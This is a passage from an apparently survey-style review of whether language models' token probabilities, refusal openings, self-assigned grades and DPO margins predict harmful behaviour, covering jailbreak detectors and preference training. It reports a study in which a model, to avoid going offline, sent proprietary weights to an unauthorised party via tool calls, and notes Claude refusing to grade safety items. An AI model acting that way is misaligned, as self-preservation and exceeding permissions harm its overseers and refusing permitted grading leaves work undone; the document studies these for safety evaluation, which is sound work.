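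Another remedy for a ceiling effect is to write harder items. By the time of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), models picked the better response well over 90% of the time on 221 comparisons from the 2021 work on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* added 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful answer should beat an evasive one. Nguyen's pairs matched nerve agents with dice problems, so more closely matched pairs might have separated the models even by counting winners.

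### Refusal openings and agreement openings

Chat models begin most refusals with a few stock phrases, so an evaluator can estimate the chance of a refusal without generating the whole response. *SDialog* (2025) illustrates this with Llama 3 8B. After harmful requests, the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its response. After harmless ones, the most probable first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a metric that adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal tokens at the first position of the response.

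The same sum can score either a model or a request. If the evaluator knows that a request is harmful, a high probability of refusal suggests that the model is behaving safely. An evaluator who trusts the model to refuse harmful requests can instead treat a high probability of refusal as evidence that an unknown request is harmful.

A single token is often ambiguous, since "I" can begin both "I can't" and "I'd be happy to help". A longer phrase is more specific but can be hard to match. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of "I can't" as a refusal score for Llama 3.2 3B. The log-probability was very low even after requests that the model refuses. When they fitted a simple model to predict the score, the cut-offs that best separated refusals from other responses lay between −28 and −26, a probability below one in a hundred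 billion. If the model often opens refusals with "I can't", the phrase should be far more probable than that. One possible cause is a small mismatch, such as a missing space, between the tokens they scored and the tokens the model produces.

The simple model's predictions of the score still separated refusals from other responses with 64% accuracy on a set of harmful requests, half of which Llama had refused. Guessing would give 50%.

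*Prefix Probing* compares refusals with agreements instead of relying on one phrase. For a request x, the score is:

s(x) = average log-probability per token of the refusal openings − the same average for the agreement openings

The method flags the request as harmful if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.5. If the averages after some request are −1.2 for the refusals and −3.0 for the agreements, s(x) is 1.8 and the method flags it. After a request for a soup recipe, the averages might be −4.1 and −0.9, giving a score of −3.2, which is too low to be flagged. With a higher threshold, the method raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful requests.

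At first the researchers wrote the openings by hand, such as "Sorry, I can't assist with this request". These worked well on Qwen2.5 72B, with an AUC of 0.912. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Qwen3 8B the AUC was only 0.299, so harmful requests tended to get lower scores than harmless ones.

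They therefore used a program to search for better openings. It takes 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests and builds candidate openings one token at a time. At each step, it keeps the candidates whose average log-probability differs most between the two groups. With the resulting openings, five of each kind, the AUC for Qwen3 8B rose to 0.840, and all eight models improved at least slightly.

The search chose agreement openings that begin with "Câm" for Qwen3 8B and some that include "denison" for Qwen3 32B. Either model is unlikely to ever start an answer this way. For these two models, which reason before they answer, the search used 60 labels from outside the model to pick out strings whose probabilities happen to shift when a request is harmful. The resulting score no longer estimates whether the model would agree or refuse. Openings also transferred poorly between reasoning models and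 ordinary chat models, so an evaluator may have to repeat the search for a new model.

The researchers compared the method with nine safety classifiers on five datasets of labelled requests. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that are flagged. A perfect score is 100. The table gives the average over the five datasets and the result on WildGuardTest, which contains many attempts to trick a model into helping.

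| Detector | Average F1 | F1 on WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix Probing, Qwen2.5 72B | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| Prefix Probing, Phi-4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| Prefix Probing, Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 66.9 | 52.5 |

On average, scores from the opening words were as accurate as the best classifiers, but they were clearly worse on disguised requests. This makes sense, because a disguise that stops a model from refusing also lowers the probability of its refusal openings. The comparison somewhat favours the method, since it covers only the three of eight models on which the method worked best. On the two Qwen3 models, its average F1 was about 79.

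The researchers also asked each of the eight models directly whether a request was unsafe. The answers had an average F1 between 83 and 87, and scores read from the opening words reached at least 91% of that on every model. So most of the information about safety in a model's direct answer also affects how it would begin its reply to the request.

### Asking the model for a grade

An evaluator can ask a model for a verdict and read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of the written answer. The technique became well known through *Constitutional AI*, which describes training a harmless assistant from written principles instead of human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues had an assistant write two responses to a harmful request. They then gave a separate feedback model the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles, such as a question about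 which response is less harmful. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and they normalised the log-probabilities of the two options.

If the feedback model gave (A) a probability of 0.7 and (B) 0.3, those two numbers became the training label. These labels gave much better results than labels that recorded only the winner. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an option given 0.7 was the better one about 70% of the time.

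They lost this advantage when they let the feedback model reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, so the model then gave that option a probability close to 1. This is another ceiling effect, and it matters for current models because many of them reason before they reply. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a label of 0.99 became 0.60. That stopped the trained assistant from giving extreme responses, but it could not restore the differences between easy and difficult comparisons. Averaging the probabilities over several separate chains of reasoning would recover some of those differences but require more computation.

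The feedback model in this procedure is an external judge that happens to answer in probabilities. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, short for implicit preference optimization, let a model judge its own responses. Their prompt contains one request and one response, and asks a question such as whether the response is appropriate. The grade is:

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The response with the higher grade in each pair wins. Each prompt contains only one response, so the order of the responses can't affect the result. Garg and colleagues tested the method on the safety part of RewardBench, a collection of labelled response pairs. GPT-4o mini agreed with the labels on 92% of pairs when it graded responses separately, 78% when it saw both and had to pick one, and 57% when it wrote a score of up to five points for each. Garg and colleagues explain that written scores are often tied,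 and that the probabilities would break these ties.

Eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters agreed with the safety labels on 70% to 93% of pairs, but the results depend heavily on the question. Qwen 2.5 7B dropped from 93% to 58% when the researchers replaced the safety question with ones meant for other kinds of task. The safety questions describe the response as a refusal, which may reward responses simply for refusing. Llama 3 8B was right on 99% of one set of pairs where the better response was to refuse, but on only 59% of a related set where the better response was to help.

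To train a model on its own judgements, Garg and colleagues had it write four responses to each request, paired the ones with the highest and lowest probability of "Yes", and applied DPO. They tested the trained models on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so we can't tell from their results whether the models became safer.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, replaced "Yes" and "No" with a scale of numbers. Their method grades requests, not responses, and aims to catch jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training. The prompt asks for a grade from 0 to 100 for how malicious the request is. The program reads the probability of each number as the next token and computes the average grade:

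grade = Σ v × P(v), for v from 0 to 100

If the model gives 80 a probability of 0.5, 90 a probability of 0.3 and 20 a probability of 0.2, the grade is the weighted average, 40 + 27 + 4 = 71. Using only the most probable answer would give a grade of 80 and ignore the other two probabilities. In practice, the program first keeps only the 20 or so most probable numbers, so that many tiny probabilities can't distort the average.

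A second prompt asks how benign the same request is, and the program combines the two grades:

combined grade = ½ × malicious grade + ½ × (100 − benign grade)

With a benign grade of 15, the combined grade in the example is ½ × 71 + ½ × 85 = 78. The method blocks requests that score above 50. By default, the model that would answer the request also grades it.

On Llama 3 8B, the method let through 2.5% of the requests from six kinds of jailbreak attack and wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless requests. Llama Guard let through 70% of the attacks when it checked the requests alone, and WildGuard let through 39%. Without the question about how benign the request is, the method wrongly blocked 29% of harmless requests. With a scale of only two numbers, it let through 11% of attacks, so the finer scale also helps.

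The number probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues call an internal safety signal, depend on what else is in the prompt. The prompt normally includes graded example requests. When the researchers removed these examples, the share of attacks that got through rose from 2.5% to 70%. The model's parameters stayed the same, but removing the examples changed the policy it had to apply, which people had chosen in advance.

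They also prove a bound on how far the grade can be from an ideal grade under the policy. The bound includes a term for the model's own error in applying the examples, multiplied by 100 on this scale, so an error of 0.05 alone would allow a difference of 5 points. The theorem helps explain why good examples matter, but it doesn't establish how accurate any particular grade is, because nobody knows the size of that error beforehand.

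### Judging a text and writing it

A model that grades its own output uses the same parameters to compute both P("Yes" | a question about the text) and P(text | request), but neither probability determines the other. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.97 when asked whether some instructions for making a poison are harmful, and still be quite likely to write them for a user who asks. Another model, trained to refuse, might never write such instructions but be poor at recognising them in someone else's text.

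A self-assigned grade is therefore a score for the request or response in the prompt. To measure how harmful the model itself is, an evaluator would still have to sample responses from the model and have it grade each one. This removes the external judge, but the model may be wrong about the same things when it grades as when it responds.

*Prefix Probing* includes a small experiment on this difference. The researchers took harmful requests from a moderation dataset, asked a model whether each was unsafe, and then had the same model answer it normally. They used a separate grading prompt to check the answers for harm. For about 5% of the harmful requests, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 8B labelled the request unsafe but still gave a harmful answer.

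## Do the probabilities predict what the model does?

A model's preference probabilities predict its behaviour well when the scored choice closely resembles the later action, but often badly when the wording, response format or surrounding task changes. Researchers have tested this by comparing these probabilities with what models write, the tools they call and the decisions they make about people.

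### One response and the class of harmful responses

The probability that a model responds harmfully to a request is the sum of the probabilities of every harmful response it could write, so the probability of any one of them can be much smaller. For example, a harmful response of 50 tokens with an average natural log-probability of −1 per token has a total log-probability of −50, which is a probability of e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. The model may still respond harmfully to the same request one time in ten. It would take about 5 × 10^20 different harmful responses, each with this probability, to add up to that total.

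Comparing the response with a safe one doesn't solve this. The same model still responds harmfully one time in ten, but the raw formula gives a harmful preference of 0.99995 if the safe response is an elaborate refusal with a log-probability of −60, and about 4 in 10^18 if it is a stock refusal with a log-probability of −10.

Scoring a supplied text also differs from free generation, because the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of that text (called teacher forcing) rather than from tokens it generated itself. Much of a response's score can therefore come from how the model would continue an opening that it would almost never write.

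A score could still be useful if it rises and falls with the rate of harmful behaviour, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Ranking accuracy and the quality of responses

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested how often preference-trained models give the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. Most of the open models they tested, such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general requests, four models gave the preferred response the higher raw probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. This is partly because preferred responses are usually longer, which tends to lower their raw probability. Dividing the log probability by length raised the accuracies to 53% or 54%, still close to chance.

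This can happen even though DPO trains on such pairs, because it rewards changes relative to the reference model, and those changes can be too small to reverse the original ranking.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability 30 lower than the dispreferred one, and the constant β is 0.1. Before training, the implicit reward margin is 0 and the loss for the pair (the quantity that training reduces) is about 0.69. If training narrows the log-probability gap from 30 to 20, the margin rises to 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The pair now counts as correct by implicit reward because its margin is positive, but the dispreferred response is still e^20 (nearly 500 million) times as probable as the preferred one. The preferred response becomes more probable only when the margin exceeds 0.1 × 30 = 3, which corresponds to a loss below about 0.05.

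Even perfect training would not always get there. Chen and colleagues derive the ratio that an ideally trained model would reach if a share α of raters prefer the first response:

ratio after training = ratio under the reference model × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

In this example, the ranking reverses only if more than 95% of raters agree on the preferred response. In practice, though, disagreement among raters is a smaller problem than training that stops long before the ideal point. With typical values of β, the ideal accuracy on AlpacaFarm was above 90% for all four models. But when Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the loss on new pairs reached its minimum when DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings.

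Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of requests on which a judge prefers the model's own response to another model's. GPT-4 judged 500 responses at each stage of the Pythia training. While the model was still close to its starting point, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the model's general ability to write.

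An evaluator who looked only at the rankings would have reported steady progress. However, the win rate measured overall quality rather than harm, came from an external judge, and covered requests from the training data. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

Later theoretical work supports the distinction between how well a model does on the pairwise objective and how it behaves. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) includes a simulation with only three possible responses, where win rate can be calculated exactly. Some of the simulated models had both a lower DPO loss and a lower win rate than others. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. The lost probability goes to responses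 outside the pair, and the pair's score doesn't measure whether those are safe.

### Better scores without safer behaviour

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a case in which training shifted probability to harmful responses. The researchers used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse harmful requests, with pairs of responses the models had generated. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training often made one refusal less likely relative to another. The loss fell as intended, but the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates dropped by similar amounts on new requests.

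A smaller experiment from the same work trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. This can happen when both refusals become less likely. Suppose "No" falls from 0.45 to 0.25 and "Never" from 0.45 to 0.05. "No" is now five times as likely as "Never", but their combined probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.30, leaving more probability for other answers such as "Yes".

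The mix of pairs in the training data matters too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) works through an example with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 points. The model has a single adjustable number, so it can't raise the first response's probability without lowering the second's. It starts with equal probabilities and an average of 1 point. In one run, DPO raised the first response's probability to 0.47 and lowered the second's to 0.21, and the average fell to 0.895 points. When each pair appeared equally often in the data, the average rose to 1.17. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, so the example shows only that the problem is possible.

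In other cases, training improves the scores without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make small Brazilian Portuguese models refuse harmful requests through DPO. In the attempt with the clearest measurements, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful response that the model itself had given. After 153 training steps, the average margin was 1.03 and the training accuracy was close to 100%, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that were not in its training data.

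The sample is small, and a true refusal rate of up to about 20% could have produced the same result. The result is still a striking failure for a model with near-perfect training accuracy. A margin has no upper limit, so 1.03 is not a perfect score, although Menezes and colleagues call it perfect. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means training moved the log-probability difference by about 10. If the model initially favoured the harmful response by more than that, it still favoured it after training.

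Their explanation is that the margin covers two fixed sequences under teacher forcing, whereas the first token largely decides what happens in free generation. They report that the log-probability of the refusals rose by about 8.5 on average, which makes a refusal roughly 5,000 times more probable. But if the first token of a refusal had a probability of 0.001 and the whole increase came from later tokens, the model would still begin that refusal only once in a thousand attempts.

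Ordinary training on examples of refusals worked much better. The final version of Menezes and colleagues' second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, as counted by a program that looks for refusal phrases in freely generated text. This figure was slightly too low. When they read the six responses the program had not counted as refusals, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure.

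A separate benchmark, in which Claude graded the quality of responses, had another measurement problem. Claude refused to grade two of the six safety items, regardless of what the tested model had written. The published averages therefore covered only four items, and nobody had noticed this in eight earlier sets of results. Free generation is closer to what users see, but the evaluator has to classify the output, and that step can fail without any visible error.

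### From a single letter to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager tested the connection between probabilities and actions most directly. They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms, which gave 252 conflicts between keeping a goal and avoiding a harm. They presented these conflicts to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms range from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

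They first checked whether the letter probabilities follow any pattern. In separate forced choices, the model compared the goals with each other and the harms with each other. From these comparisons they gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity, and used them to predict the original choices:

log-odds of the harmful letter ≈ constant + a × goal importance − b × harm severity

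With only three fitted numbers, this formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts left out of the fitting. Goal importance alone explained 23%, and harm severity alone 30%. The model tends to choose the harmful letter more readily when the goal is important and the harm is mild, so the probabilities are evidently not arbitrary.

Jaipersaud and Creager used a two-stage protocol to test whether the model acts on these choices. The model first answers with a letter for either the harmful action or refusal. It then has to call one of two tools, one that carries out the harm and one that declines, and the instructions allow it to reconsider. In some runs the model picked its own letter, and in others the researchers inserted one so they could also see what the model does after a letter it would rarely pick.

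After an inserted harmful letter, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses, or about 98%. After an inserted refusal letter, it did so in 71 of 2,520, or about 3%. With slightly different percentages from a fitted model that adjusts for the prompt's wording and order, the overall relationship is:

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × P(harmful letter)

Using the same two constants for every conflict worked almost as well as letting them vary by conflict. In this setting, an evaluator could read the letter's probability instead of sampling.

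However, this setup makes it easier for the probabilities to predict the model's action. The model's earlier answer is still in the conversation, and the two tools restate the two options, so the test partly measures whether the model stays consistent with that answer. Evaluators usually want to know what the model would do if it had not first been asked to choose a letter.

Jaipersaud and Creager therefore rewrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios. When the model still answered with a letter, the added context reduced the log-odds of harm by about 7.5 on average. A reduction of that size would lower a harmful probability of 0.5 to about 0.0005. The scenarios preserved the order of the conflicts better than the values, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean an identical order). A score from the bare version could therefore help find the riskier conflicts, but it would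 be a poor estimate of the risk in any one of them.

They then changed how the model had to respond, and finally placed the same conflicts in a simulated mailbox where the model could take several steps. The table shows how often the model resolved the conflict, either by doing harm or by refusing, and how often those resolutions were harmful. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall harmful rate.

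| Setting | Conflict resolved | Harmful share of resolved cases | Overall harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, one letter (from probabilities) | 1 by design | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Scenario, action described in words | 0.917 | 0.521 | 0.478 |
| Scenario, tool call | 0.869 | 0.849 | 0.738 |
| Mailbox, messages open and harmful action named | 0.768 | 0.590 | 0.453 |
| Mailbox, messages open, harmful action not named | 0.585 | 0.434 | 0.254 |
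| Mailbox, messages unopened | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.028 |

The harmful rate nearly doubled from the letter to the tool call, although the scenarios described the same facts. In the last mailbox setting it was 0.028, but 84% of the runs reached no resolution. The model mostly failed to find the relevant messages or to do anything decisive with them. A more capable agent might get further and cause more harm, so this low rate is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

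The gap was large in one conflict, where the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. In the bare forced choice, the harmful letter had an average probability of 0.84, but in the fictional scenario it was below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt. Yet when the model had to describe its next step in words or make a tool call, it chose the harmful action all ten times in each format.

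The wording may explain part of this reversal. The forced-choice question describes the option as a transfer of weights to an "unauthorized outside party", which names the harm just before the model answers. In free text, the model wrote that it would send a "checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel. The scenario says that the bundle contains restricted weights, but the model has to connect that fact to sending the bundle. If this explanation is right, the forced-choice letter measures whether the model endorses an action already labelled as wrong, while the free response also depends on whether the model recognizes that the action is wrong.

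An external judge labelled the written responses and the mailbox runs. One of the researchers checked 30 mailbox runs without seeing the labels and agreed with the judge on 25. In the setting with open messages and no named action, they agreed on only six of ten, mostly because the judge counted some polite requests as threats. The mailbox rates are therefore approximate. A larger limitation is that all these results come from one model, released in 2024, so the 98% and 3% may not hold for other models, particularly those that reason before they answer.

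### First tokens and written answers

Earlier studies had found that the first token can be a poor predictor of the rest of the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues. They compared the option with the most probable first token to the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2 had fewer mismatches, with 13.3% for Llama 2 70B.

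Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The first-token method ranks the answer letters even when the model is about to decline, so it records an answer that the model never gives. On MMLU, a large knowledge test, Llama 2 7B refused every question about moral scenarios, but the first-token method would have recorded an answer to each one. This is a serious weakness for harm scores, because models are most likely to refuse requests about harm.

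Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, generally reduced the mismatch for most models but did not eliminate it. Adding a sample answer could make it worse. With a sample that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

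In five of the six models, the written answers were also less sensitive to option order than the first-token probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same advantage with a wider range of changes to the prompt. The two methods were similarly robust only for a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

These models are old, and newer ones follow formatting instructions better. But a recent model shows a different mismatch, between the probability of a first token and the quality of the solution that follows it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced two versions of Gemma 4 31B to begin their solutions to maths problems with different tokens. In the base version, solutions were correct 70% of the time after the most probable token and 55% after the twentieth. In the chat version, the top token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth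 about 3 in 10 million, but the solutions were almost equally good after either.

Chat training made the model much more certain about how to begin a maths solution, but the opening it favoured was no better than the alternatives. This may not hold for refusals, because "I can't" commits the model to a kind of answer far more than the usual opening of a maths solution does. The result is still a reason not to treat an extreme probability as strong evidence about the outcome.

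### Preferences, stereotypes and decisions

A model's preferences may not affect its other work, even when its choices are consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave each model writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition.

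The models' preferences between outcomes had no detectable effect on the quality of their work. Judges who could not see which outcome was at stake chose the work done for the preferred outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, where chance is 50%. The test could detect differences in effort, since work done after direct encouragement to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. The models did react to plain harm in the prompt. When success would fund a clearly harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor.

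*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found in one test that the recipient of a donation affected how long models persisted at the task that would lead to it. Persistence and quality are different measures, so both results could be right. An evaluator who finds that a preference does or doesn't affect one kind of behaviour can't assume the same of other kinds.

The same question arises in research on social bias. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight recent models to divide 100 probability points among levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. Seven gave clearly more high-status points to surnames from elite families than to common ones. The models then assessed identical applications for jobs, fellowships and legal aid under different surnames. Elite surnames made almost no difference to most models' assessments,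 and how strongly a model associated them with high status barely predicted how much they affected its assessments (a correlation of 0.20). With eight models, that estimate is very uncertain. The models also gave their probabilities as written numbers, which may not match their token probabilities.

Older studies compared intrinsic measures of bias, taken from inside the model or from its probabilities, with extrinsic measures, taken from a practical task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found no reliable correlation between the two across hundreds of trained models. Its intrinsic measures used word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, so the study is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

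*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared how much the results of each measure differed between groups, across 19 language models. One of the measures, StereoSet, uses sentence probabilities. Its correlations with stereotypes in the text that the models generated were −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion. None was statistically significant, and all should have been clearly positive if StereoSet scores predicted those stereotypes. Another measure based on log-probabilities matched behaviour somewhat better than one based on embeddings, though not for religion.

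Part of the problem was that the measures covered different things. When Cao and colleagues restricted the comparison on race to groups that appeared in both datasets, the correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.08, which is still negligible. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) also found only weak and inconsistent correlations among 28 masked language models, including versions modified to reduce bias. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers computed it on different data.

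Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that such mismatches hid a real connection. In their main test, the model reads a sentence that mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. For the intrinsic version, they compare the log-probabilities of the two occupations. For the prompted version, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and use its written answer. They measure bias the same way in both versions, as the difference in how often the model picks an occupation for "he" and for "she".

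The two versions correlated at 0.94 or higher across 40 occupations in each of four models. On other questions, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. This is the best evidence that probabilities can predict written answers. But both versions ask about the same sentences and offer the same options, so, like the two-stage protocol, this comparison only tests behaviour very close to what the probabilities measure.

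The correlations also describe differences between occupations within one model. An evaluator comparing the safety of several models needs scores that rank them correctly. Sivakumar and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B had the lowest average bias on both measures. Llama 3 8B had the highest by log-probability, at 37%, compared with 34% for Mistral 7B and 29% for Falcon 40B. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, Llama 3 8B's bias was 26%, slightly lower than Falcon's 27% and Mistral's 29%.

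## Does the score track harm or something else?

A score can be consistent and even predict a model's behavior without measuring harm. It may instead reflect how the responses are worded, how confident the model is, or which of two unsafe responses is less bad. If a model grades its own responses, training can change the grader as well as the responses.

### Wording

The probability of a response depends on its exact words, while its harmfulness depends mostly on what it means. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied how this affects the implicit reward, which compares a response's probability under the trained model and the reference model. They compared it with an explicit reward model. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model computes its reward from the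 hidden representation, a list of numbers inside the network that summarises the request and response:

explicit reward = u · h(q, a)

Here h(q, a) is the representation of request q with answer a, and u is a list of learned weights. After a small training step on one pair, the explicit reward of a new response changes in proportion to:

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(dispreferred))

Suppose the preferred refusal has the representation (1, 0), the dispreferred instructions have (0, 1), and a reworded refusal has (0.9, 0.2). The dot product of the reworded refusal with the difference between the first two, (1, −1), is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The reworded refusal's reward therefore rises too, even if it shares no words with the original, because representations partly encode meaning.

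The implicit reward depends on the tokens themselves. In an invented example with one-token responses, training raises the probability of "I" (the start of a refusal) relative to "Sure", but "Sorry" and "Here" never appear in the training pairs.

| Token | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| "Sure" (dispreferred) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
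| "Sorry" (not in the pairs) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| "Here" (not in the pairs) | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so those of "Sorry" and "Here" both fall to about 56% of their earlier values. Their implicit rewards are therefore equal, and the score still can't be used to distinguish a new refusal from new compliance after training. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens with any unseen tokens if responses are one token long and the hidden representations stay fixed. Accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues. An explicit reward model can still rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

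With longer responses, an implicit reward model can rank the wrong response higher instead of scoring the two equally. In one experiment, the researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, because raising the probability of one way to agree can lower the probability of others.

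Razin and colleagues also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on less artificial data. Some were trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and others on RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
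| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths solutions | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths solutions from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The most striking result is that the implicit reward became almost useless on maths solutions from another source, dropping from 97.2% to 51.5%. The subject was the same, but the solutions looked different.

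A model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with a graph puzzle that asks for a route through every point and back to the start. Their implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy but never produced a correct route. This result counts against another explanation some researchers had suggested, that an implicit reward model has the harder task because it must learn to do both.

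Removing the reference model from the formula also left the gap in place, so the subtraction doesn't cause it. A grade based on the probability of "Yes" behaved like an explicit reward model, which suggests that asking a model about a response is less sensitive to wording than using the response's own probability.

None of these tests concerned harmful responses, but they suggest that a model that learned to prefer one style of refusal could get a poor harm score on pairs with refusals in another style.

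The implicit reward doesn't always generalise worse than the explicit one. When models trained on chat had to rank maths and code, the implicit reward scored 72.0% and the explicit one 62.1%. An external model's score can also reflect wording rather than harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Safe RLHF, an earlier training method that uses a separate cost model to score harm. A novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this harmless response a score of 0.80, on the unsafe side, which the paper attributes to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking".

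Researchers can test how much the score depends on phrasing by wording each response several ways and checking whether the score stays about the same. If it changes sign when a refusal begins with "Sorry" instead of "I can't", the original result mostly reflected phrasing.

Very improbable wording causes a different problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward and searches the whole vocabulary for the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Some of the most extreme values belonged to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and another gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-ratio is 9.2. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 0.7, although it matters far more to what the models write. The researchers therefore multiply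 the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted difference = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

In this example, the junk token's value becomes about 0.00000005 and the ordinary token's 0.21. The same correction would be hard to use for whole responses, because almost any particular response of ordinary length has a tiny probability.

### Confidence

Safety training teaches models to refuse in a few familiar ways, so a score may register that familiarity instead of safety. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, use the model's uncertainty while it writes as a sign of harm. Their measure is entropy, which they compute from the next-token probabilities at each position and average over the response:

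entropy at one position = −Σ P(token) × log P(token)

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33 nats, while four equally likely tokens give 1.39.

Shen and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four chat models, and in each model the safe responses had lower average entropy than the harmful ones. The last column shows Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the values.

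| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 |
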